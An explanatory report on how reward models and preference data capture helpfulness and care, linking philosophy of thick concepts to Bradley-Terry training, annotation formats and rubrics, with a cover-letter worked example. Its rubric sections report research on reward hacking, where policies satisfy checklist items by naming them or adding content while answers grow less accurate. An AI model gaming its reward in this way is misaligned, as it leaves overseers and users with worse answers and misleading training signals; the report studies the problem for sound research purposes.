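# What Reward Models and Preference Data Capture of Helpfulness and Care

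## Evaluative point, and how a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives text a numerical score. The text is usually a chat assistant's possible reply to a user. Developers train the reward model on preference data, which records how annotators (people, or sometimes other AI models) compared two or more replies to the same request and which one they marked as best. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score higher. Developers of most large chat assistants have used some version of this method, largely because people find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write down what makes a reply good.

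In these comparisons, "better" usually means something more specific, because developers ask annotators which reply is more helpful, honest or considerate. People call an act helpful because of what it does for someone, and caring because of how it attends to someone. The same sentence can help one person and be useless to another, so a score that tracks helpfulness has to change from case to case as people's judgement does. A score that tracks a sign of helpfulness, such as length or a friendly tone, will look right only as long as the sign and helpfulness occur together. Moral philosophers worked on a closely related problem decades before reward models existed, when they asked whether someone could learn to apply a word like "kind" without understanding why anyone would want such a word.

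### Thick concepts and what they are for

Philosophers sort evaluative concepts into thin and thick. Good, bad, right and wrong are thin, because a speaker who calls an act bad condemns it but hardly describes it. Kind, cruel, selfish, tactful and courageous are thick, because they both evaluate and describe. For an act to be selfish, for example, it isn't enough that it is bad; the agent must also have put herself ahead of others to some degree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thick Ethical Concepts*). R. M. Hare drew much the same distinction between words in 1952, but the label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams held that thick concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. The facts determine whether an act was brutal, for example, and its brutality often gives someone a reason to act.

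"Caring" belongs with "kind" and "tactful". "Helpful" fits less neatly because it is less descriptive and applies to a wider range of replies. A helpful reply might be a number, a recipe or a refusal to do a student's homework. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still uses "helpful", along with "novel" as applied to a research paper, as an example of a concept that people oversimplify when they treat it as an observable feature.

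The evaluative point of a value word is the interest or concern that explains why people use the word and guides how they apply it to new cases. "Industrious" is praise only among people who prize hard work, as in something like the Protestant work ethic, and without that background it is hard to see why anyone would use the word. The point of "helpful" is that people have aims and difficulties and want to know what will get them further. The point of "caring" is that people need others to notice how they are and respond.

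### Why an outsider might get stuck

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell asked what an outsider to a moral community could learn by watching it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, names the outsider Theo and sets out the reasoning in steps. McDowell's opponents, Hare among them, think that a value word has two separable parts, a neutral description that fixes what the word applies to and an attitude of approval or disapproval. If they are right, Theo could learn the description alone and use it to predict which new acts the insiders will call kind, without trying to see what they admire in those acts. McDowell doubts that anyone could always do this, and concludes that some value words have no free-standing description.

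The description need not be part of the word's meaning. Someone might discover a neutral pattern behind a value word, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains, using "chaste" as its example, that McDowell's argument also counts against this possibility, if it works at all. If there were such a pattern, Theo could follow it and ignore the sexual morality that gives the word its use.

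Theo does not have to share a community's values to anticipate how it will use a concept. Williams, who took up the argument, allowed that an observer can do this if he grasps in imagination what the concept is for. According to Williams, the observer still lacks a term of his own that picks out exactly the same things and is independent of the interest behind the local term. He can speak of "what they call F", but that phrase relies on their concept. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon restates the idea as the claim that one has to understand a thick concept's evaluative point to trace where the concept stops applying.

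McDowell expects Theo to fail because the cases may have nothing in common that Theo could describe in his own terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects some of the usual examples. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines a young child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share despite the risk to her teeth. Each new fact can reverse the verdict, and the list of such facts has no obvious end.

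Two acts cannot differ in kindness if they are alike in every other respect. Philosophers call this dependence on neutral facts supervenience, and McDowell accepts it. But Theo needs a neutral fact shared by all the acts that get the same verdict, and supervenience guarantees only that acts with different verdicts differ in some neutral fact.

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, turns this into a definite thesis. The shape of a concept is whatever all the things that fall under it have in common. An evaluative concept is shapeless in non-evaluative terms if that common feature is itself evaluative, so nobody could coin a neutral word for it. Her main example is tact. Someone can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, by staying and drawing attention to herself, or even by being impolite, as when she interrupts a speaker who is about to make a blunder. A feature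 that makes one act tactful can make another tactless, so no useful rule will list the features in advance.

Roberts argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts do not split into parts must accept shapelessness, and that shapelessness readily explains why outsiders fail. She acknowledges that her case does not prove it. She also describes a rival account, in which a neutral pattern exists but is too hard to detect directly, so Theo's success is very unlikely rather than impossible. The rival account is the more interesting one for people who train neural networks, because a network may well detect patterns that no anthropologist could.

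Hare thought the outsider's task was easy. He wrote that a person who doesn't value kindness can still see whom other people call kind, and can predict that they will extend the word to someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the neutral description whose existence is in dispute. But he also thinks McDowell's side needs to explain what it is to grasp a point in imagination without accepting it, and he finds the two sides trading intuitions about Theo. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, is harsher, saying that philosophers often invoke the argument although nobody has actually made it. On one reading he considers, sharing the insiders' interest matters only as motivation. Someone bored by stamps will never master stamp collectors' jargon, but we can't conclude anything about the jargon itself from that.

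Väyrynen's reply goes further than either. He is willing to grant that neutral description cannot fully capture value concepts, but he denies that this has anything to do with value. "Painful" is hard to define without relying on an understanding of pain, and philosophers have had notorious trouble defining even "horse" or "red". Biologists' terms for bodily structures may behave in the same way, because knocking out a gene can leave development undisturbed while removing a particular group of cells disrupts it. He thinks such cases show only that one cannot always replace a word with others that do not presuppose it. He takes no side on whether value concepts are in fact shapeless, writing that for all he knows the claim may be true or false.

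### What labelled examples can teach

A reward model in training is in a position similar to Theo's. It receives cases and the insiders' verdicts on them, usually without explanation. If what kind or helpful acts have in common can't be described without evaluative terms, one might conclude that the model can only acquire an imitation of kindness and helpfulness.

If "kind" cannot be fully defined in the same way that "horse" cannot, the lack of a definition does not by itself prevent a model from learning the concept. Image classifiers learn to pick out horses from labelled photographs without a definition. Shapelessness, if true, rules out writing kindness down as a checklist of neutral features, but it does not obviously rule out learning the concept in some other way. Blomberg reports an argument by Jonathan Dancy that connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks,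 show such learning to be at least possible.

A reward model also starts with more than Theo had. Developers usually build it from a language model that has already processed a vast amount of writing by people who understand the point of calling something "kind" or "helpful". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that language models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, but doubts that human decisions alone carry enough information about them. This doubt is part of the broader objection that preferences are too thin to represent values. A reward model may therefore be more like Williams's observer, who can imagine his way into the local outlook, than like Theo, who does not try.

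The remaining problem would arise even if evaluative concepts were not shapeless, because any finite set of labels fits many rules. If the kinder reply in every training pair is also the longer one, the labels support "kinder" and "longer" equally. Simon Blackburn, whom Blomberg cites, argued that people find concepts with a neutral shape easier to teach and learn. Something similar probably holds for machines, in that training will tend to settle on a simple feature over a subtle one when both fit the labels equally well.

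Väyrynen assumes, out of charity to his opponents, that insiders apply their words correctly, but we can't assume that of annotators, who may be in a hurry, enjoy flattery, or lack the means to check a claim. A reward model that predicted every label would have learned what annotators call helpful, which is the borrowed expression that Williams left his observer with. Only cases where the annotators' habits and the value of helpfulness lead to different verdicts would show whether the model had also learned the evaluative point. How a given model behaves in those cases is a matter for experiment, and neither side of the philosophical dispute predicts the result.

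### From two replies to a score

Suppose a woman has just received her third job rejection in a month and is about to apply again. She gives a chat assistant the job advertisement, her CV and her cover letter, mentions the rejections, and asks it to check the letter. The employer requires a bookkeeping certificate. She has one and lists it on her CV, but her letter doesn't mention it, which is a serious fault. Here are four possible replies.

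| | Names the missing certificate | Misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attentive** | Picks up that she has begun to blame herself, tells her that the problem is one missing line in the letter, and drafts the line | Picks up the same worry, tells her that her experience comes across well, and encourages her to send the letter |
| **Curt** | "You left out the certificate. Put it in the first paragraph." | "Fine. Fix the comma in line two." |

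Her message and the documents together are the prompt. Developers use a language model to write two replies to it, then show both to an annotator and record which one the annotator prefers. They repeat this for many thousands of prompts. Each record contains the prompt, the two replies and a label, and often nothing else.

To make the reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. They connect these numbers to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics that also serves to rank players from the results of their matches. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of replies A and B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then:

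P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Suppose the attentive reply, which names the certificate, scores 1.2 and the curt reply, which misses it, scores 0.5. The gap is 0.7 and the formula gives about 0.67, so roughly two in three annotators should prefer the attentive reply.

Training fits the scores to the labels using a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the labels. For each pair, the loss is −log P(preferred over rejected), with the natural logarithm. If the annotator chose the first reply, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40. If the annotator chose the second, it is −log 0.33, or about 1.10. An optimisation algorithm changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred replies relative to rejected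 ones. A pair's effect on the scores is large when the model ranked it wrongly and shrinks as P approaches 1. The model can learn to score replies by any feature of the text that separates preferred replies from rejected ones, whether or not the annotators had it in mind.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both would make them 11.2 and 10.5 and leave the probability at 0.67. A high score therefore indicates only that people are likely to prefer the reply to a lower-scoring one for the same prompt, and both might be poor. The scores rank replies, and the gaps between them express how lopsided the preference is, but they don't record the reasons for it. The 0.7 in the example could come from the certificate, the reassurance or the first reply's greater length. The formula also doesn't distinguish a firm two-to-one split among annotators from a weak leaning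 that all of them share. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) treats the mismatches it found between people's rankings of words and reward models' scores as an illustration of how hard it is to give language a single number without its full context.

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this process drives the policy towards text that scores well and reads badly, a failure that researchers call over-optimisation. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Averaged over the policy's replies, the quantity to maximise is:

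r(reply) − β · log(π(reply) / π₀(reply))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The policy that does best on this measure multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two replies above, the trained policy writes the first about twice as often as the second when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it writes the first about 1,100 times as often, so a preference that one annotator in three did not share can become a near-certainty in the assistant's behaviour.

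Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the same relation to replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log(π/π₀), which measures how far the policy has moved towards a reply. The labels are the same, so they contain no more information about the annotators' reasons.

### Manner, substance and their substitutes

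The rows of the table differ in manner, which is how a reply addresses the person through its tone, attention, tact and directness. The columns differ in substance, which is what a reply contains, including its facts, advice and warnings, and what it omits. Outcome is what happens to the woman afterwards, such as whether she corrects the letter, gets an interview or gives up for the week. Outcome is a large part of why people value help, but a reward model that processes only text has no access to it, and the annotator can usually only guess at it.

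A proxy is a feature that correlates with a value in the data and that annotators, a reward model or a policy track instead of the value itself. Length and agreement with the user are common proxies. This report uses the nonstandard term "proxy collapse" for cases where labels, a reward model or a policy track one or a few proxies and no longer track the value.

Two imaginary reward models show how easily this can begin. One adds 2 points for warm phrasing, the other adds 2 points for naming the missing certificate, and both ignore everything else. Suppose the preferred reply is warm and names the missing certificate, while the rejected reply is curt and doesn't mention it. Both models predict the label with a probability of 0.88 and incur a loss of 0.13, so training on such pairs cannot favour one over the other. Any other pairing of the four possible replies would distinguish the models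 to some extent, because they would assign different probabilities to the label. They prefer different replies in only one pairing, where a warm reply that doesn't mention the certificate is compared with a curt reply that does. The first model gives the warm reply a probability of 0.88 of being preferred, and the second gives it 0.12.

Manner matters in itself and is not just a proxy for substance. The woman has begun to suspect that she is the problem, and noticing this is part of caring for her. It also changes the substance of the best of the four replies, because it is the reason for telling her that the fault lies in one line of a letter and not in her record. The attentive reply that misses the certificate addresses her worry but leaves her to send a letter that will probably get a fourth rejection. People may reasonably disagree about whether to call that caring.

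By contrast, a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that, job hunting can be tough" is decoration. It would suit anyone who had mentioned a job search, and an editor could delete it without changing the rest of the reply. A rough test is whether the wording depends on something about this person, though Roberts's impolite but tactful interruption is a reason not to judge care by surface wording. If the woman had written that applications close in ten minutes, the curt line about the certificate would probably be the more caring reply, because a paragraph of sympathy would take up time she did not have.

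Decoration is also easier to learn than noticing what a particular person fears, because the same few phrases recur in thousands of replies, while noticing takes different words each time and depends on the details of her message. An annotator who favours attentive replies will often reward both together. To learn the difference, a reward model needs pairs in which one reply responds to the fear and the other offers only the phrase.

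## Choosing what annotators judge and how the judgement is recorded

Developers who collect preference data have to decide what to ask annotators and how much detail to record about each judgement. If they record only which reply each annotator preferred, annotators who chose the same reply for different reasons leave identical records.

Developers mostly ask annotators to make one overall choice, rate several attributes separately, or check a reply against written principles or a list of criteria. Some researchers want a fourth format that would record what people attend to when they apply a value and why it matters to them.

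### One overall choice

In the simplest format, an annotator compares two replies and picks the one that better meets a criterion such as helpfulness. Two papers from Anthropic did much to spread this format. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) proposed that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Bai and colleagues followed it in 2022 with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and many later researchers trained or tested their own models on Anthropic's comparisons.

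The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn one score per reply from these choices. The dataset doesn't record why annotators made them, though they may have had excellent reasons. If the woman with the cover letter has only ten minutes left to apply, an annotator can prefer the curt reply for that reason, even if whoever wrote the instructions never thought about deadlines. The great advantage of an overall choice over a list of criteria is that it draws on everything the annotator understands about what help is for. But the developer then has thousands of choices and must work out from the texts alone what the annotators were responding to.

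### Ratings by attribute

NVIDIA tried to record more in its HelpSteer datasets. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness (the overall verdict), correctness (facts and errors), coherence (clarity and consistency), complexity (the expertise needed to write the reply) and verbosity (the amount of detail relative to the request). None of the five is about manner. An annotator who finds a reply cold can lower its helpfulness score, but the score does not record the reason.

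At least three people rated each reply, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.465 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, added reviews and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. By then the team had discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two replies each.

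Some of that improvement came from removing conflicting ratings. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most closely and dropped replies whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can reflect personal preference as well as misunderstanding. For a value like care, the dropped replies may include many where thoughtful people differ about what a person needed. All the annotators lived in the United States, as did those for the first dataset, and *HelpSteer* (2023) warns that its ratings are likely to reflect what Americans consider helpful.

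A reward model trained on these ratings predicts a score for each of the five. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed meaning, so a helpfulness score of 1 out of 4 is poor regardless of the other reply. Wang and colleagues also argue that a model that predicts verbosity separately can distinguish length from quality, while a model trained only on which reply annotators preferred might confuse them.

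RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. One base model ranked 88.8% of the pairs correctly after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's comparisons. The annotation format does not explain the whole difference, because the same base model reached only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which rates replies on the same five attributes. The original HelpSteer had one annotator per reply, and the replies were weaker. Careful annotation probably mattered more than the number of attributes rated.

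Scores for different attributes can also be closely correlated even when annotators rate each one separately. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so each accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. This may be because helpfulness on those prompts depends mostly on accuracy, or because annotators formed one impression and used it for both ratings. Verbosity, by contrast, has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness.

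Ratings can come from an AI model instead of people. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 gave over a million judgements of about 250,000 conversations, on qualities that include helpfulness and honesty. AI ratings make a dataset of that size affordable, but they record GPT-4's judgement of helpfulness, which is one step further removed from the person who needed help than a human annotator's. ArmoRM, a reward model that learned partly from GPT-4's output, gives each reply a separate score for each attribute. Gutierrez and colleagues used its helpfulness and honesty scores separately to rank more than 4,000 language models, which a single overall score would not have allowed.

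Training needs one number, though, so someone has to combine the attributes. Suppose annotators rate two of the cover-letter replies from 0 to 4 for substance and manner. The curt reply that names the certificate gets (4, 2), and the attentive reply that misses it gets (2, 4). With equal weights both total 6, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each an even chance of winning and training favours neither. The total no longer shows that one reply is brusque and the other leaves out what she most needs to know. With a weight of 0.7 on substance and 0.3 on manner, the curt reply wins by 3.4 to 2.6, so the result depends on weights the annotators did not choose.

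A weighted sum can also prevent a balanced reply from ranking first, even when many people would pick it. Suppose a third reply scores (3, 3). With equal weights it ties with the other two, and with any other weights one of the lopsided replies beats it. A developer could instead score each reply by its lower rating, which gives 2, 2 and 3, or vary the weights with the prompt so that manner counts for less when the user is in a hurry. Either way, the developer has to decide how substance and manner combine.

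For its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA went back to having annotators combine a response's qualities into one overall preference, this time recorded on a graded scale. Unlike a plain choice, the grade distinguishes a strong preference from a slight one, but it does not show whether the preference was based on substance or manner.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want and have a person or, more often, another language model judge replies against the text. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known documents of this kind. The principles apply to every request, and the judge has to interpret them for each one. The reward comes from the judge's verdicts. The record includes the principles, but it includes the judge's reasons for applying them a particular way only if the developer has the judge write them out.

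The word "helpful" leaves a lot to the judge. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful might provide the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or only explain the concepts, and "helpful" fits all three. If the developer later adds "but be safe", nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact in the next unusual case.

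This criticism is strongest against short principles. A longer document can explain why helpfulness matters, rank it against other considerations and work through hard cases, including exam questions. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law, which is also text, from their criticism because it has precedents and settled procedures for interpretation. The student's case needs an account of what help is for, and a developer can put that in a document. Someone still has to test whether the judge uses it.

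### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a response, usually specific to one prompt. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model starts from a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). If w is a criterion's weight and c is its mark, then:

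reward = Σ(w × c) / Σw

They phrase pitfalls positively, so a reply earns the weight of a pitfall item by avoiding the fault. Their rubrics cover medicine and science, but a made-up one for the cover letter illustrates the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | Curt, names the certificate | The same, plus a stock phrase of sympathy | Attentive, misses the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing certificate | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
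| States where to put it | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges her discouragement | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafts the missing line | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids telling her that a faulty letter is ready | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **0.72** | **0.92** | **0.19** |

A rubric keeps more of the reason than the formats above. Anyone can see that the attentive reply lost because it missed the certificate and told her to send the letter anyway. But the middle column shows how little it takes to satisfy a criterion. "I'm sorry to hear that, job hunting can be tough" raises the reward by 0.19, exactly as much as noticing that she has begun to blame herself would. A better criterion would ask whether the reply answers her suspicion that she is the problem. To write it, someone has to understand what caring for her would involve, so a rubric moves that task from the annotator to the rubric's author.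 (A blank reply would score 0.25 by avoiding the pitfall, which is more than the attentive reply gets.)

Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", worked worse than a separate rubric for each prompt. This is to be expected if what counts as helpful varies from case to case. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%. Training on ratings that compared each reply with a reference answer gave 31.7%, and training on rubrics gave 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best relative gain over plain ratings was about 7%.

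In their strongest variant, the judge received the whole rubric and gave the reply a single rating, without using the formula. This is an overall judgement again, with the rubric as a reminder of what to look for. It avoids fixed weights, but the rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

The larger worry is that rubrics give much less weight to what a reply should avoid, or whether its claims are true, than to what it should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what each one checks. Items that check whether a reply contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items about avoiding something or about whether the claims are true carried 8.6%. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, whose rubrics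 were written by physicians, at 76.1% to 22.5%. It probably arises because rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might mislead, ramble or overstate.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model against medical rubrics, using an accurate grader. Three leading models chose the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but chose the original model's replies on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The imbalance seems the likely cause of this decline, but the researchers did not retrain with different weights to test that.

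*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured more directly what an additive rubric rewards. The study edited answers that a model had written before any rubric training, either naming a checklist item without discussing it or adding substantive material that nobody had requested. In medicine, naming an item raised the reward 32% as much as adding the material did. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item produced no measurable increase, so the wording of the criteria matters a good deal. Still, adding relevant material that no criterion mentioned raised the reward in every domain tested.

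Graders also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science, and was more often too generous than too strict. Across all their training runs, about a third of the undeserved credit went to replies that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A criterion for care would often have several parts, for instance that a reply should acknowledge her worry and tell her that the fault lies in the letter.

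Some designers have changed the instructions or the arithmetic in response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the model that writes the rubric to focus on whether each part of a reply advances the task, rather than produce a checklist of things to mention. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the grader raises the weight on each thing to avoid until the penalty for doing it is at least as large as what the reply could gain by adding more content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero whenever an essential criterion scores below one half, so extras can't make up for a serious failure. Under that rule, the attentive reply that misses the certificate would get 0 instead of 0.19.

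### Keeping the reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* traces the problem to the idea of preference, which it classes as a thin concept. Mathematically, preferring A to B only means ranking A above B. The ranking might reflect what someone would choose, what they would enjoy more or what they think best all things considered, and "A over B" looks the same in each case. Judging whether a reply is helpful also requires estimating what the user is trying to achieve and deciding whether the reply brought them closer to it. Someone who knows only which reply the user preferred doesn't know the reasoning behind that preference, and will struggle to predict what the user would think of a new reply.

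The paper proposes modeling human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the first stage, a person assesses the options by each value separately. In the second, she weighs those assessments against one another as far as the situation allows, and may leave some options unranked. In the third, she acts on whatever ranking she has. An annotator comparing the cover-letter replies might judge the curt reply more useful and the other kinder, give usefulness more weight because of the ten-minute deadline, and pick the curt reply. Without the deadline, the same assessments could lead her to pick the kinder one. A preference label records only the final decision and attribute ratings record the separate assessments, so neither shows how she weighed them.

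The authors say these stages describe people and are not a design for AI systems, but they sketch one way to put them into practice, using a reward with several components. Some components could take absolute priority over others, or could have a minimum that must be met regardless of gains on other components. The zero-reward rule for essential criteria is a simple version of the same idea.

Edelman and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Beyond Preferences*, extend the argument by contrasting preferences and plain text with what they call thick models of value. A preference record looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or under social pressure, and it can't record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Text can include these reasons, but it can just as easily contain a slogan, with nothing to distinguish the two. A thick model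 restricts what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence, without prescribing which values people should hold.

In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what a person would attend to in choosing what to say to her, for example whether the words are supportive or compassionate. The method records what the person attends to as the value, provided that the person does not treat it as a mere means to something else. A preference survey on the same case would split people into camps, and asking for principles would elicit phrases like "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

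An entry of this kind for the cover letter might have a judge attend to whether the woman can see that the fault is in the letter and not in her. That comes close to stating the point of care in this case, and it explains why the stock phrase is inadequate. But Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Training an assistant on such entries would still require a judge to turn them into scores, and the result would closely resemble a rubric with unusually well-chosen criteria.

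### What a single score can express

A reward model can learn a rich rule from many preference labels even if each label is thin. It computes its score from the entire prompt and reply, so the score can depend on the woman's deadline, her tone and anything else in the text. Numerical scores can reproduce any complete and consistent ranking of a finite set of replies, however subtle the reasons behind it. *Beyond Preferences* similarly accepts that utility functions, the economist's version of such a score, are very expressive, but describes them as so loosely constrained that a person's choices cannot determine which one is right.

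The reply refutes the claim that a score could never follow helpfulness, but it does not show that comparisons will lead a model to such a score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions explain the same preference data. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt is harmless because it does not change the trained assistant's behaviour. The ambiguity is harmful when two features always occur together, as for the imaginary models that scored only warmth or only the certificate. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not resolve it.

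Two reward models can rank every pair of replies the same way and still train different assistants. If one model scores the attentive reply 0.7 higher than the curt one, then with β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the assistant trained on it would write the attentive reply about twice as often as the curt one. If the other model scores it 1.4 higher, its assistant would write it about four times as often. A test that checks only which reply scores higher would not distinguish the two models.

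An annotator's stated reasons can help show what she was rewarding. If she adds "it caught the missing certificate", the remark is evidence against the theory that she was rewarding warmth, which the label alone leaves open. It isn't proof, because people do not always know what moved them. Carefully chosen pairs can provide much of the same information. Edelman and colleagues observe that to find out whether someone values integrity, one has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, and that one must already understand integrity to know which trade-offs to ask about. Likewise, a designer who pairs a warm reply that misses the certificate with a curt one that names it has already used an idea of what help is for, even though the resulting label is a single bit.

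Choosing different pairs doesn't help when people cannot trade off the values involved. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equal, a slight improvement to one, such as a little more income in the new country, would make her prefer it, but often it doesn't. A single score for each option cannot represent this, because when two scores are equal, any increase in one breaks the tie. The paper cites experiments in which people have preferences like this, and suggests that developers represent them with several scores or a range.

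This matters little for most requests to a chat assistant, since a good reply to the woman with the cover letter can be both candid and kind. It matters more when a grieving man asks whether he could have prevented his wife's death. An honest answer and a consoling one may differ, and annotators may be unable to rank them, but the assistant still has to reply. A single total can't distinguish this conflict from a trivial choice, since the two answers may score equally in both cases. Scoring honesty and kindness separately would preserve the conflict, which could then count as a reason for the assistant to find out what he wants to know before answering.

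### How researchers describe values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked at how often alignment researchers go beyond preferences. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, including the two from Anthropic, and kept the 94 that treat values as a central topic. Two team members read each one and answered a list of questions about it. The team reports that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and that 82% use preferences as a stand-in. It also reports that 66% describe values thinly and 3% thickly.

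The 3% figure is less reliable than it looks. Pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper was thin or thick only 52.8% of the time. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. They also use "thick" largely as anthropologists do, for a description that places a value in its social setting. A paper could explain carefully what helpfulness is for and still count as thin if it ignored culture. The four starting papers also all helped to establish training on human feedback, so papers that cite them will tend to focus on preferences.

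The finding that most papers leave values undefined had higher agreement, at 75.1%. One of the four starting papers, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, acknowledges that its procedure fits GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the team's own labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

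### Which format to choose

An overall choice makes most sense where competent people can recognise a good reply more reliably than they can explain why it is good. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rules to check mathematics and runs code to see whether it works, but still relies on reward-model scores for creative writing and for matching human preferences. Tact is probably closer to creative writing than to mathematics. Annotators can also make an overall choice quickly, so a developer can pay more people to judge each pair. Asking each of them for a sentence of explanation would recover some of the information that the label loses.

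Attribute ratings let a developer change the trade-off between attributes later without collecting new labels. A company that finds its assistant too blunt can give manner more weight, but only if it collected ratings of manner, which HelpSteer2 did not. Ratings also show when both replies are bad.

Rubrics suit requests where an expert can state what an adequate answer must contain, as a doctor often can. They are the easiest format to audit because anyone can read a criterion and object to it. Written principles cost less than rubrics and cover requests that no rubric author anticipated, so a developer might reasonably use principles for general conduct and save rubrics for areas where omissions are dangerous.

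Structured models are the most expensive because each entry requires an interview and some analysis. They are worth considering mainly where people disagree about what care requires and a developer will have to justify its answer, as in the case of the girl considering an abortion. A majority vote between two replies would pick one without giving the developer any reasons to offer the people who were outvoted.

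## Finding out what the preference labels express

A preference dataset contains prompts, replies and annotators' choices, but usually not the reasons for those choices. Researchers have mostly looked for the reasons by testing one suspicion at a time. For example, if they suspect that annotators favour long replies, they check whether word count predicts the choice. This only works for features that somebody has already thought of. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches a dataset for recurring differences between replies, describes them in words and tests which ones predict the choice.

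### How the method works

The team first computes an embedding for each of the two replies. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar numbers. Subtracting one embedding from the other largely cancels what the replies have in common. If both cover-letter replies name the missing certificate but only one notices that the woman has begun to blame herself, the difference should mostly reflect the self-blame.

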